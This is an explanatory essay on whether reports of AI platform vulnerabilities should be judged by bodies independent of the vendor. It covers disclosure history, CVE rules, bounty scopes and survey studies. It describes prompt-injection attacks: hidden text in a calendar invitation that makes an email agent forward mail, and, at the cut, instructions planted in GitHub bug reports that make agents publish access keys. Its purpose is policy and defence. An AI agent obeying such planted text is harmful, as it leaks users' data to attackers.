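# Should disclosure rules for AI platform vulnerabilities require triage independent of the vendor?

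## What is triage, and what would make it independent of the vendor?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the usual way for an outsider to report a security flaw in software. The outsider tells the vendor privately, the vendor gets time to prepare a fix, and the public learns of the flaw later, on a date that the two have agreed or that one of them has announced. The practice developed around operating systems and web servers, and companies that sell AI products have since adopted it. Triage is the judging of the report between the private report and the public notice, and the vendor usually does it. Proposals to change this differ in which judgements they would take from the vendor and how much power they would give to whoever judges instead.

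### One report, from discovery to publication

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that reads its customers' email and keeps their calendars. A security researcher sends herself a meeting invitation with a line of white text at the bottom, which a person would not notice, instructing the agent to forward the last ten messages in the inbox to an outside address. The agent reads the line and forwards the messages. This is a prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that an AI system reads and the system treats that text as an instruction.

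The researcher is the finder, and the company is the vendor, the usual term for whoever makes and maintains the affected product. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University is a coordinator, a third party that passes reports between finders and vendors and may publish them. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes what should happen next. The finder writes to the vendor, which checks the report and acknowledges it. Two or three business days is a reasonable limit for a first reply, according to CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The vendor then tells the finder when a fix will be ready, and the finder agrees to publish nothing before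 that date, which is called an embargo. The finder may test the fix. Finally, the two exchange drafts of their advisories, the public notices that tell users what was wrong and what to do, and publish them on the same day.

A CVE record follows soon after. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each vulnerability one identifier, so that scanners, security teams and journalists can refer to it consistently. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers, each within a set scope. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) gives the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first chance to assign or refuse an identifier, and that CNA is often the vendor. OpenAI is a CNA for its own products (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026, as Heath Callahan reported on the site Forkast.

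When disclosure goes smoothly, only the finder and the vendor look at the evidence before publication, and the vendor decides whether there is anything to publish. Coordinators mostly get involved when something has gone wrong or the case is difficult. CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* lists inexperienced reporters, cases with many vendors, and disputes between reporter and vendor.

### Four decisions inside triage

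Analysts who follow CERT/CC's *Report Validation* ask whether a report is in scope, whether it is credible and valid, and what priority it deserves. It is easier to see what an outside body could take over if we divide triage into four slightly different questions: whether the report is real, whether what it describes is a vulnerability, how severe it is, and who must be told.

The first of these decisions can go wrong when the vendor's analyst replays the invitation and the agent ignores it. Language models can respond differently from one run to the next. If this attack works three times in ten, an analyst who tries it twice has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of seeing nothing and closing the case. Ten tries would cut that chance to under 3%. When a real vulnerability is dismissed this way, it stays unfixed and nobody goes on to rate or announce it. The opposite mistake, accepting a report with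 nothing behind it, wastes engineers' time. CERT/CC would rather make that mistake. Its analysts start by presuming a report credible, and they give confirmation by someone who is neither reporter nor vendor the same weight as the vendor's own. CERT/CC also advises anyone who declines a report to explain why and allow an appeal, though it has in mind an appeal to the same people with more information.

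Next, suppose the vendor reproduces the attack but denies that it is a vulnerability. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". The vendor writes the explicit policy. It might reply that the agent is supposed to act on the mail it reads and that the manual warns customers about strangers' invitations. It might also cite a rule in the same document that bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique does not normally count as a vulnerability, and describe its injection filter as such a technique. If the reply stands, a working method of stealing mail gets no CVE and no advisory. If the vendor runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports, the finder probably goes unpaid.

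Some of these refusals are right. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out that everyone expects machine-learning models to make mistakes. A repeatable way to evade a spam filter is worth reporting, but a single message that slips past is hardly worth a report. They use "flaw" to mean any condition or behaviour that breaks a safety or security policy, whether or not an attacker can use it to steal or damage anything. AI products need this wider term because many people would not call a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse, a security vulnerability. OpenAI leaves jailbreaks out of its CVE policy and sends them to other channels. The CVE Program tells CNAs to lean towards assigning an identifier when a case remains unclear after an honest effort to decide.

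Severity determines how soon engineers start work. The vendor of the email agent might rate the flaw low because a careful customer would have switched off automatic reading of invitations, but CISA warns suppliers not to assume that customers have followed the hardening advice. A rating that is too low delays the fix in favor of new features and leads customers to put off precautions, while one that is too high takes engineers away from worse problems. Severity can also affect what counts as a vulnerability. Some CNAs use what MITRE, the non-profit that runs much of the CVE program, describes as a "bug bar" and give identifiers only to vulnerabilities above a certain risk, so a flaw rated low gets no public record.

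The next question is who must be told. If the vendor changed the agent overnight without telling anyone, new thefts would stop, but customers whose mail was stolen during the previous month would have no reason to check, and rivals whose agents read invitations the same way would stay exposed. If the vendor told everyone too early, attackers would learn how to exploit agents that were still vulnerable. CISA and its partners want vendors to avoid both silent fixes and blanket non-disclosure agreements.

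### How the vendor came to be the judge

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) says the organization has coordinated disclosures since it opened in 1988. In the early years, the accepted practice was to report a hole to the vendor or to a response team like CERT/CC, which would arrange a repair and limit what the public learned. Many finders distrusted this arrangement. On 5 November 1993, Scott Chasin launched Bugtraq, a mailing list for the open discussion of security holes. README's *From subversives to CEOs* recalls that the list began without a moderator, so posters did not have to wait for an intermediary to process a report.

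The movement around such lists took the name "full disclosure". *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Rauch, 1999) defends it with two arguments against reporting flaws quietly. Honest finders are often not the first to know about a flaw, and attackers may have had an exploit for months before anyone told the vendor. Exploits had also surfaced between notification and patch, so secrecy did not reliably protect users even while it lasted. Critics answered that publication armed attackers faster than overworked administrators could respond. Rauch granted that published exploits could do real damage, but cited a recent flaw in Microsoft's IIS web server that left millions of machines vulnerable, of which relatively few were attacked. That is only one case, chosen by a founder of the company that ran Bugtraq. The article is more persuasive when it notes that many people who posted to the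 lists had told the vendor first, which suggests that the two camps differed less in practice than in their slogans.

Full disclosure did away with triage before publication altogether. Readers did the sorting themselves, afterwards, with the exploit often in front of them.

From 9 October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) undertook to publish every vulnerability reported to it 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. It could publish sooner if attacks were under way, or later if the repair required changes to a standard, and it would not distribute exploits. It adopted the policy because finders who saw no responsible route to publication were going public to pressure vendors into acting. People mostly remember the deadline, and Google's Project Zero team later built its own policy around one. But CERT/CC's policy also had it form its own assessment, and a vendor that disagreed could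 do no more than have its objection published too. CERT/CC was therefore already triaging independently of the vendor, at least for the reports it had the staff to handle.

Today's norm leans further towards the vendor. In the extracts in HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, CERT/CC's guide still presents CVD as a balance between telling everyone everything at once and never telling anyone, neither of which is best for society. But in the 2026 joint guide, CISA has the supplier's own staff assess validity and severity, and calls suppliers "best positioned" to assign CVEs to their own products. Suppliers may choose to use outside coordinators instead of their own programme or alongside it. There are good reasons to rely on the vendor, which has the source code and the engineers and is usually the only one that can make the repair. But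 the vendor also has the most to lose if triage produces an embarrassing answer.

### What changes when the product is a hosted AI service

People who buy ordinary software have their own copies of it. The finder can keep the vulnerable version, a coordinator can install it, and anyone can compare it with the patched one. The vendor cannot alter the evidence in those copies.

An AI platform, meaning a model together with the services, agents and tools through which people use it, mostly runs on the vendor's machines. Cattell and colleagues note that users usually cannot tell which version of a model they are talking to, and that nobody outside can reproduce a problem once the vendor has fixed it. Suppose an outside reviewer takes up the email-agent case a month after the vendor rejected it, sends the invitation fifty times, and nothing happens. The attack may never have worked, or the vendor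 may have quietly repaired it in the second week or replaced the whole model for an unrelated reason. The reviewer cannot tell which without a preserved copy of the old system or its logs. Cattell and colleagues add that a vendor can reject a valid report on statistical grounds, by claiming that the model errs no more often than it should, and outsiders cannot check that claim. Some flaws in AI models also resist complete repair, so even the vendor may not have clearly distinct flawed and fixed versions to compare.

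When a vendor hosts its own software, one change can protect most customers within hours, with no update to install. Cloud companies long concluded that customers therefore didn't need to be told about the flaw. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) describes that practice and announces its end for critical flaws in the company's cloud services, which now get CVEs even when customers need to do nothing. Such records are workable. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-41105 (GCVE-0-2026-41105)* (2026), an entry in a database kept by Luxembourg's incident response centre, covers a flaw in Microsoft's Azure Monitor and carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". OpenAI, by contrast, generally gives no CVE to problems on its own servers. The CVE Program forbids CNAs to refuse a CVE solely because of the type of technology, and names cloud and artificial intelligence among its examples. The word "generally"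 leaves OpenAI some room for exceptions, but a policy based on whose servers contain the flaw comes close to what the rule prohibits.

The dispute over independent triage concerns reports that outsiders send to AI companies about the companies' own systems. Headlines about "AI vulnerabilities" are often about flaws that AI systems find in other people's software. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities, found by its Claude models, to 680 open-source projects, and knew of 629 patches. In that work Anthropic is the finder, and the volunteers who maintain the projects are the vendors. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which sets the rules for that work, does not generally cover outsiders' reports about Anthropic's own systems, which have a separate policy. The large number of machine-found flaws affects the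 dispute chiefly because everyone shares the same pool of analysts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) includes a forecast of 70,135 new CVEs for 2026, up from 48,171 the year before, and the CVE Program has drawn up a pilot role for AI companies because its existing process was not built for such numbers.

### Four grades of independence

"Independent" can mean several things here, and a vendor can truthfully claim some of them while keeping the last word.

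Triage is usually in-house, meaning the vendor's employees judge reports about the vendor's product. In contracted triage, the vendor pays an outside firm, often a bug bounty platform, to judge them. Such a firm may be more consistent than a busy product team, and it sees reports from many companies. But the vendor writes the firm's instructions, can overrule it and can decline to renew its contract. Anthropic's work on open-source software is an example of contracted triage at scale, though the finder pays instead of the vendor. By November 2026, six outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of Claude's findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic cautions that the firms may have got some wrong, and the dashboard doesn't show how often maintainers agreed with them.

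In advisory review, a body that the vendor neither employs nor pays gives a non-binding opinion. CERT/CC may offer independent testing when a vendor and a reporter disagree about whether a vulnerability exists or how severe it is. The adjudication panel that Cattell and colleagues propose for AI flaws would also be advisory, unless vendors agreed in advance to be bound by its rulings.

In binding review, the outside verdict has some effect whether or not the vendor consents. Only this grade fully meets the definition of vendor-independent triage, which requires a body that the vendor neither employs nor pays and whose verdict the vendor cannot veto. The CVE system contains a working example. If a flaw is already public and the vendor's CNA refuses an identifier or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists. If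 it finds one, it has at most another 72 hours to have a different CNA assign the identifier. While the flaw is still secret, a finder whose report the CNA rejects must use a dispute procedure instead.

MITRE's CNA of Last Resort can make such an assignment after a valid dispute, within MITRE's part of the CVE hierarchy. It publishes records only for flaws that are already public, does not act as coordinator, and gives disputed cases no more staff time than other requests. Its outside decision is binding on whether the flaw enters the catalogue but on little else, since it cannot order a repair or make anyone pay a bounty.

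The degree of independence depends more on the power being used than on the organisation using it. For example, CERT/CC acts only as an adviser when it tests a disputed flaw and tells the vendor what it found, but it can publish over the vendor's objection.

### Four candidate rules

Four rules cover most of what a reformed disclosure norm might contain. The last column shows what happens to the email agent after its vendor wrongly rejects the report.

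| Rule | What it requires | What happens to the rejected report |
|---|---|---|
| A. Fixed deadline alone | Details become public a set number of days after the report, whatever the vendor thinks of it | The finder publishes on the due date, and readers judge for themselves |
| B. Escalation | The vendor triages first; after silence or rejection, the finder may go to an outside body | The outside body tests the attack and gives a verdict |
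| C. Independent triage of every report | An outside body judges each report from the start | The vendor never had the power to reject it |
| D. Public record | Every report and its outcome go into a public register | The rejection stands, but anyone can see that it happened and later check it |

Rule A moves only the decision about telling the public and leaves the other three with the vendor, or with nobody. Rule B moves the judgements about validity and severity, but only in contested cases, and its effect depends on whether the outside body's findings are advisory or binding. Rule C moves those judgements in every case and needs by far the most staff. Rule D leaves every decision with the vendor and relies on exposure. The rules are easy to combine. CERT/CC's policy of 2000, for example, combined a deadline with an outside assessment.

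A public register can list flaws that are still open and avoid much of the risk of helping attackers by publishing hashes instead of the findings themselves. Anthropic publishes a hash for each of its findings, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from the hash, but anyone who later receives the text can confirm that it matches. Anthropic reveals the project's name and the type of bug only when the disclosure window closes, and an entry it withdraws keeps its hash and date. The ledger held 7,349 entries in early November 2026. Anthropic keeps this ledger as the finder of the flaws. A vendor that kept one for the reports it received could leave out an awkward report, so the finder would need a receipt or a way to make the entry herself.

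Each rule could also be a professional norm, a contract term or a law. As a professional norm, it would bind through reputation alone. CERT/CC's guide is an example, and CERT/CC disclaims any authority to say how things ought to be done. As a contract term, it would bind those who signed. Nobody has to join the CVE Program, but organisations that become CNAs must follow its rules, and its board can revoke their status. Contracts can also hinder disclosure, as when a bounty's terms forbid the finder to publish. The CVE Program addresses one version of this problem by removing a CNA's right to decide first if it accepts requests for identifiers only under terms that restrict assigning and publishing them. As law, a rule would bind vendors that never agreed to it, and a regulator or court could enforce it. CISA notes that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act already obliges suppliers to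 maintain a disclosure policy, but a vendor with a published policy can still make itself the sole judge of every report.

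## How do AI companies judge reports about their own products?

An AI company that triages reports about its own product has a financial and reputational stake in the outcome. That stake alone is a weak argument against vendor triage, since engineers decide every day whether their own code is broken and nobody proposes to take that decision away from them. The objection to vendor triage is narrower. It concerns who bears the harm when a valid report is rejected, and who can notice the mistake.

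### The conflict-of-interest argument

The argument starts from the premise that accepting a report burdens a company more than rejecting it, which takes only one email. Suppose the company behind the email agent accepts the report about the poisoned invitation. It then owes the researcher a bounty, its engineers stop building features, and customers who read the advisory want to know whether anyone took their mail. The repair may also make the product worse, for example by stopping the agent from acting on strangers' invitations, which some customers bought it to do.

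When a company wrongly rejects a report, users bear much of the harm because the stolen mail is theirs. The company may also lose customers or face a lawsuit, but only if someone notices the thefts and traces them to the agent. That is difficult when the agent sent the messages with permissions its owner had granted. By the time someone does, the manager who wanted the report closed may have changed jobs.

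Users choosing between two email agents can compare prices and features, but they also cannot see which reports each company has rejected. The person who reported a problem knows that it was rejected but has often agreed not to discuss it. A company that dismisses reports too readily therefore loses few sales to more careful rivals, so competition does little to correct it.

If all this is right, vendors will reject more reports, and rate more of them as low severity, than their users would want. This would happen even without bad faith if analysts leaned towards the answer that costs the vendor less when they couldn't decide whether the agent had misbehaved.

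An example with invented figures shows where the bias should appear. Suppose that acting on a report costs the vendor $20,000, whether or not the report is right, and that rejecting a real vulnerability costs the vendor $50,000 on average and its users $450,000. If *p* is the chance that the report is right, a vendor that counts only its own losses should act when 50,000*p* > 20,000, or when *p* is above 40%. A vendor that also counts its users' losses should act when 500,000*p* > 20,000, or when *p* is above 4%. The two vendors would therefore treat a report differently only when *p* is between 4% and 40%. A report of an attack that works only sometimes, or of behaviour that the designers might have intended, can easily fall in that range.

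### What can be said for the vendor

The vendor knows the system best. It has the source code, logs and old versions of the model, so it can tell whether another safeguard would have stopped the agent from sending the email. A neutral outsider who sees only the agent's output may well judge this less accurately than the vendor, despite the vendor's bias. This is a good reason to let the vendor examine a report first, and to require any outside body to consider its evidence. It is a weaker reason to let the vendor make the final decision, particularly when the vendor and the reporter agree about what the agent did but disagree about whether it should have, because source code can't settle how much risk a customer should accept.

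Companies also have reasons to want good reports. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A company that cheats researchers risks losing them to other programmes or having them publish the flaw on social media. In the arithmetic above, this reputational risk makes a wrong rejection worse for the vendor and so lowers its threshold for acting. The effect of bounties is less clear. They attract skilled researchers, but each payment adds to the cost of accepting a report, and the largest payments probably go to flaws that hardly anyone at the company would dispute.

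AI companies also have to sort useful reports from poor ones. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* counts more than 140 AI reports in the programme's first year, of which about one in six led to mitigations. Automation has since made sorting harder. In October 2026 Google stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its bounty for open-source software after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. The submissions had overwhelmed reviewers, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. That programme covers ordinary software as well as anything AI-related, but the same tools can write reports about chatbots.

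A high rejection rate is not evidence of bias when most reports are worthless, because a fair judge would also reject most of them. Better evidence would be the share of rejected reports that a neutral expert with access to the vendor's records would have accepted. Surveys of the people who file reports are a rough substitute.

### What bug hunters and maintainers report

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, ran three linked studies of people who look for bugs in return for bounties. They asked 56 hunters to list what made the work attractive or difficult, reduced the answers to 54 factors, had 159 hunters rate those factors, and interviewed 24 people at length. Among 16 difficulties, slow or missing replies ranked first, and dissatisfaction with the response, such as a lowered severity rating or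 reward, ranked second.

The rankings come from a model in which each factor has a worth, π, and the chance that a hunter rates factor *j* above factor *k* is π*ⱼ*/(π*ⱼ* + π*ₖ*). Slow replies have a worth of 0.130 and legal threats 0.028, so a hunter has about an 82% chance of rating slow replies the bigger problem. Disappointing verdicts rank just below slow replies, at 0.120, followed by unclear scope at 0.082.

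Sixteen interviewees recalled disagreeing with a company's evaluation of a bug, usually about whether it counted as a vulnerability, how severe it was, whether it duplicated an earlier report, or whether they could publish. These are mostly judgement calls, where a conflict of interest would be expected to cause trouble. But eight hunters said that programme managers misunderstood reports because they read them hastily or lacked technical knowledge, while five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying. One of the five described a pattern in which the company asks for more information, fixes the bug, lowers the severity and stops replying. Each interview covered only some of the 54 factors, so these counts can't show how common any complaint is among hunters generally.

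Whether a vendor misjudges reports out of carelessness or greed matters for reform. An outside reviewer wouldn't save money by denying a bounty, but could misread a report as easily as the vendor does and might know the product less well. A company's silence is also ambiguous, because it may hope the finder will go away or may have only two analysts to read four hundred reports. Its users remain exposed in either case.

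Akgul and colleagues also asked about help from bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which resembles the contracted triage described earlier. Hunters can ask a platform to mediate, but it generally cannot override the company's final assessment. Eight interviewees criticised mediation, while five praised it, mostly because a mediator could explain a technical point to a manager who had missed it. Four thought platforms favoured the companies that pay them. In the larger survey, triage by platform staff ranked last among 13 platform features. One interviewee said the platform's severity rating is irrelevant because the company decides the payout anyway. However, five interviewees had good experiences with platform triagers, who specialise in dealing with hunters.

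A weakness of the survey as a test of vendor bias is that hunters were judging how their own work was received, and nobody checked whether the rejected reports were right. The responses date from around 2019 and 2020, before chatbots were common. Nine interviewees acknowledged that hunters cause some of the trouble, and one admitted skipping the scope rules and submitting reports that broke them.

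*A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024) draws on interviews with maintainers. One said reports were "almost guaranteed to be high severity" because hunters chose the maximum for every rating in the hope of a larger bounty or a CVE. Some wanted a credibility score for hunters. Seven also mentioned "software ego" when discussing report review, which suggests that pride in one's own code can distort a verdict even where little money is at stake. Together, the two studies suggest that finders have reasons to overstate severity and vendors have reasons to understate it, and the vendor usually has the final say.

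### Rejecting a whole class of reports in advance

A vendor can reject reports in advance by declaring a type of flaw out of scope. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, measured how often AI companies do this. They took product lists in nine AI-related categories from Gartner, a market-research firm, and merged the duplicates, which left 264 companies. They looked for each company's disclosure policy in security.txt files (where a website's owner can post a contact for security reports), on the platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, through search engines, and finally on the company's own site.

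Ninety-six companies (36%) had no discoverable way to report a vulnerability. Another 21 gave only a contact address or similar channel, about 16% had a disclosure programme that did not pay for reports, and 40% ran a bug bounty.

The team collected 168 policy documents and sorted their contents into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour (a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers). Only 48 companies, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers divided the AI passages in those companies' policies into 422 units for closer coding. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 units and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa, which accounts for chance agreement, of 0.82. The first author coded the rest. The team also used archived versions to trace 205 AI-related policy changes between 2018 and 2025.

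The table gives their counts for the flaws that matter most here. Each count is the number of mentions in company policies, and it leaves out companies that took no position on the flaw.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
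| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (confident invention) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Piao and colleagues put the acceptance rate for hallucination reports at 17% in their introduction and 14% in their results. The counts support 14%, and the 17% looks like one divided by six instead of seven. The difference hardly matters, because one more company accepting such reports would double the rate. The 71% rate for prompt injection is more reliable but still rests on 14 mentions. It doesn't mean that 71% of AI companies accept prompt injection reports, because most of the 264 companies state no position.

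Familiarity explains the whole table better than self-interest does. Vendors accept reports of problems that resemble an ordinary security breach, whoever the victim is, and resist those that they find hard to verify or repair. Some of the results do fit the conflict-of-interest argument. Vendors nearly always accept reports of model extraction, and Piao and colleagues suggest this is because it takes the vendor's intellectual property. Vendors exclude harmful output, which mainly hurts other people, about half the time. But unauthorised access to data also hurts customers, and every policy that mentioned it put it in scope.

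Eight vendors said they excluded flaws without demonstrable impact, seven described the supposed attack as expected behaviour of the model, five cited poor reproducibility, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the flaw directly. An outside reviewer might accept several of these reasons. "Expected behaviour" deserves the most suspicion, because the vendor that builds the product also decides what to expect from it. The paper's title comes from a more careful version of this argument in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, where Google explains that some features are inherently open to misuse, and that the right response is often to limit misuse at scale and leave the feature on.

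Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles:

- **Proactive** (46 companies, 17%). These companies tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, give definitions, examples or guides. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to an ordinary list without much explanation, and eight, including OpenAI at the time, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.
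- **Silent** (115 companies, 44%). These have a policy or contact but have not updated it for AI. They may accept AI reports all the same: Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code, although its policy never mentions such flaws.
- **Restrictive** (103 companies, 39%). This group consists of the 96 companies with no reporting channel and seven that explicitly refuse AI reports.

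"Restrictive" is a harsh name for a group of mostly companies that publish no policy, some of which may be young firms that have not written one yet. Only seven of the 264 companies refuse outright. The study also doesn't cover private bounty programmes or how vendors handle the reports they receive, so it measures declared policy, not fairness. Still, for more than a third of these companies, the finder's first problem is that nobody has offered to judge the report. A right to challenge the vendor's rejection would help only if it also covered vendors that never answer.

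### Who else hears about a report

The premise that users cannot see rejections depends on what happens to a report after someone files it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI runs two of them, Anthropic and Google run one each, and the other eight belong to coordinators such as CERT/CC, public incident databases and similar bodies. The researchers were designing their own reporting tool, which gave them some reason to emphasize gaps, but most of the features they recorded are visible on public forms.

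Three of the 12 let people report anonymously: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, CERT/CC's form and the AI Incident Database. Nine have a way for reports to become public, and eight have some process for sharing them with other organisations. OpenAI's "Report Content" form, which takes complaints about what its models produce, offers none of these options. Reports that fall outside the security bounty may therefore end up in a channel with even less outside visibility.

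Even where a route to publication exists, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers make reports public or share them with competitors whose models could plausibly have the same flaw. Finders therefore have to notify each company themselves. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic explicitly asks anyone whose discovery affects several AI services to send each organisation a separate report. This at least leaves finders free to warn other companies, but researchers told Longpre's team that they often had to fill in many forms with overlapping questions, and some didn't know that the OpenAI and Anthropic channels existed.

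The forms also collect too little of what a later reviewer would need. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has seven fields, while MITRE's ATLAS form has 53. Most reporting systems record the model's name, but they leave its version and how the finder reached it (through an app or a programming interface) to an open text box, if they cover them at all. Without the version, it may be impossible to re-examine a disputed report about a hosted model.

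Only two of the forms, CERT/CC's and Google's, include a question about whether the flaw is already public or soon will be. Coordinators and developers told the researchers that they need this information to set priorities. If attackers can already read about a flaw, keeping the report confidential protects nobody. Publication also allows binding outside review through the CVE system.

### The terms that four large companies offer

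OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all invite outsiders to report flaws in their AI products. All four separate security flaws from objectionable content to some degree, but they differ in which problems they count as security flaws.

| Company | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks and harmful content | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mention by name; the bounty covers infrastructure and code | Out of scope for the bounty; a separate email address takes reports | Anthropic, at its "sole discretion" |
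| OpenAI | In scope for the safety bounty if the attack works at least half the time | Out of scope, apart from occasional private campaigns | OpenAI's own bounty teams |
| Google | In scope where it leads to harm such as data theft or rogue actions | Jailbreaks out of scope; other channels take content complaints | A single panel reviews rewards |
| Microsoft | Critical or Important if it exposes or misuses another user's account or data | In or out of scope depending on context, without a severity rating | Microsoft, guided by a published scale |

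When OpenAI (2026) opened its safety bounty in March 2026, it agreed to accept injections that make a victim's agent leak data or do harm, provided that the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. The invitation attack that worked three times in ten would not qualify, though it would still be useful to an attacker. If each attempt is independent, four invitations to the same person would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁴), and an attacker who wrote to ten thousand people once each could expect to compromise about three thousand mailboxes. The threshold has a sensible purpose, because analysts cannot easily confirm an attack that they cannot repeat, and OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. But OpenAI could have served that purpose without excluding such attacks by asking for a measured success rate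 over, say, fifty attempts.

Anthropic sets some rules for particular products. In the bounty policy it posted on 7 May 2026, it explains that when a user lets its coding agent, Claude Code, accept its own edits automatically, the agent can change any file in the working folder, and other software may then execute those files. Anthropic considers this the user's responsibility, not a vulnerability. It also warns that it will probably close reports of certain ways around Claude Code's permission prompt as duplicates, because a broader fix is under way. Both positions are defensible, and publishing them is better than surprising finders with them, but Anthropic alone decided who carries the risk. It has other channels for reports about model behaviour, including a form for "universal" jailbreaks (those that work across many harmful questions) on biological threats.

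Google reorganised its AI rewards in October 2025 after two of its managers conceded that the scope "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. To qualify, a report must now concern a problem in which interaction with a language model or similar system is integral, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek reported that base rewards reach $20,000 for an attack that alters a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data. Google had earlier given practical reasons for excluding jailbreaks. They typically affect only the user's own session, and it is hard to pay only the first reporter when nobody can tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. These reasons explain why Google doesn't want to pay for jailbreaks, but they are less persuasive as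 reasons not to record them.

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced a public severity scale for AI flaws to make the company's assessments clearer to outsiders. Under the current version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data without the victim clicking anything, and Important if the victim has to click. The email-agent attack would probably be Critical. Some other ratings are debatable. Stealing a confidential model is Critical, while using a model to extract another user's confidential input is only Important. This puts the company's loss above the customer's, and an outside body might have reversed the order, though Microsoft's order may be right because nobody can recall a stolen model. A finder can hold Microsoft to the ratings it has published, but Microsoft reserves the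 right to classify anything unlisted at its own discretion.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, the limit CISA recommends, and OpenAI aims to do the same. Neither sets a deadline for deciding on the report. Anthropic promises its best efforts to finish promptly, and OpenAI promises to share noteworthy progress. An automatic receipt could meet the three-day limit, but the bug hunters in Akgul's interviews also wanted timely severity ratings, payments and patches.

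The confidentiality terms matter more after a company rejects a report than before. OpenAI asks finders to keep details private while it works on a fix, and agrees to coordinate a date once the fix or a sufficient mitigation is in place. Its CVE policy does not cover cases where OpenAI decides not to fix the reported flaw. Anthropic states that it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until they have its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. A finder could argue that a report Anthropic has rejected does not describe a "vulnerability" and so falls outside the rule. Relying on that argument would be risky, because Anthropic's promise not to take legal action applies only to people who, in its "sole determination", have made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Anthropic does work to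 disclosure deadlines when it reports flaws to others, and generally publishes full technical details 30 days after a patch becomes available.

Safe harbour is still worth having. Sixteen of Akgul's 24 interviewees considered bounty programmes without it risky, and Piao and colleagues found it in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the rest. OpenAI's bounty rules on Bugcrowd in July 2024 extended the protection to research on model behaviour that the company did not normally pay for, so a finder could at least test a jailbreak without fear of a lawsuit.

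Those same OpenAI rules came closest of all these terms to offering an appeal. OpenAI started from Bugcrowd's standard severity ratings and could change them at its sole discretion, but it had to explain any downgrade to the finder. This is less than the appeal that CERT/CC recommends. Anthropic's bounty policy, OpenAI's CVE policy and Microsoft's severity scale contain no such procedure. A finder can ask the bounty platform to mediate, which rarely binds the company, or dispute the refusal of a CVE, which affects only the public record. Otherwise the finder can drop the matter, or publish and hope that the company still considers the research good-faith.

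## What happened when researchers and AI companies disagreed?

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack on three AI agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three companies had already paid him or his colleagues for reporting it, but none had issued an advisory. In the same month a security firm published a flaw that Anthropic had refused to call a flaw. Both disputes were mainly about judgement, since the companies eventually conceded most of the technical facts.

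### Three bounties and no advisory

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software projects and can start an automated job whenever someone files a bug report or proposes a change to the code. Some projects give these jobs to an AI agent, along with the access keys it needs. Guan showed in *Comment and Control* (2026) that a stranger could plant instructions in a bug report or proposed change and get the agent to publish those keys.

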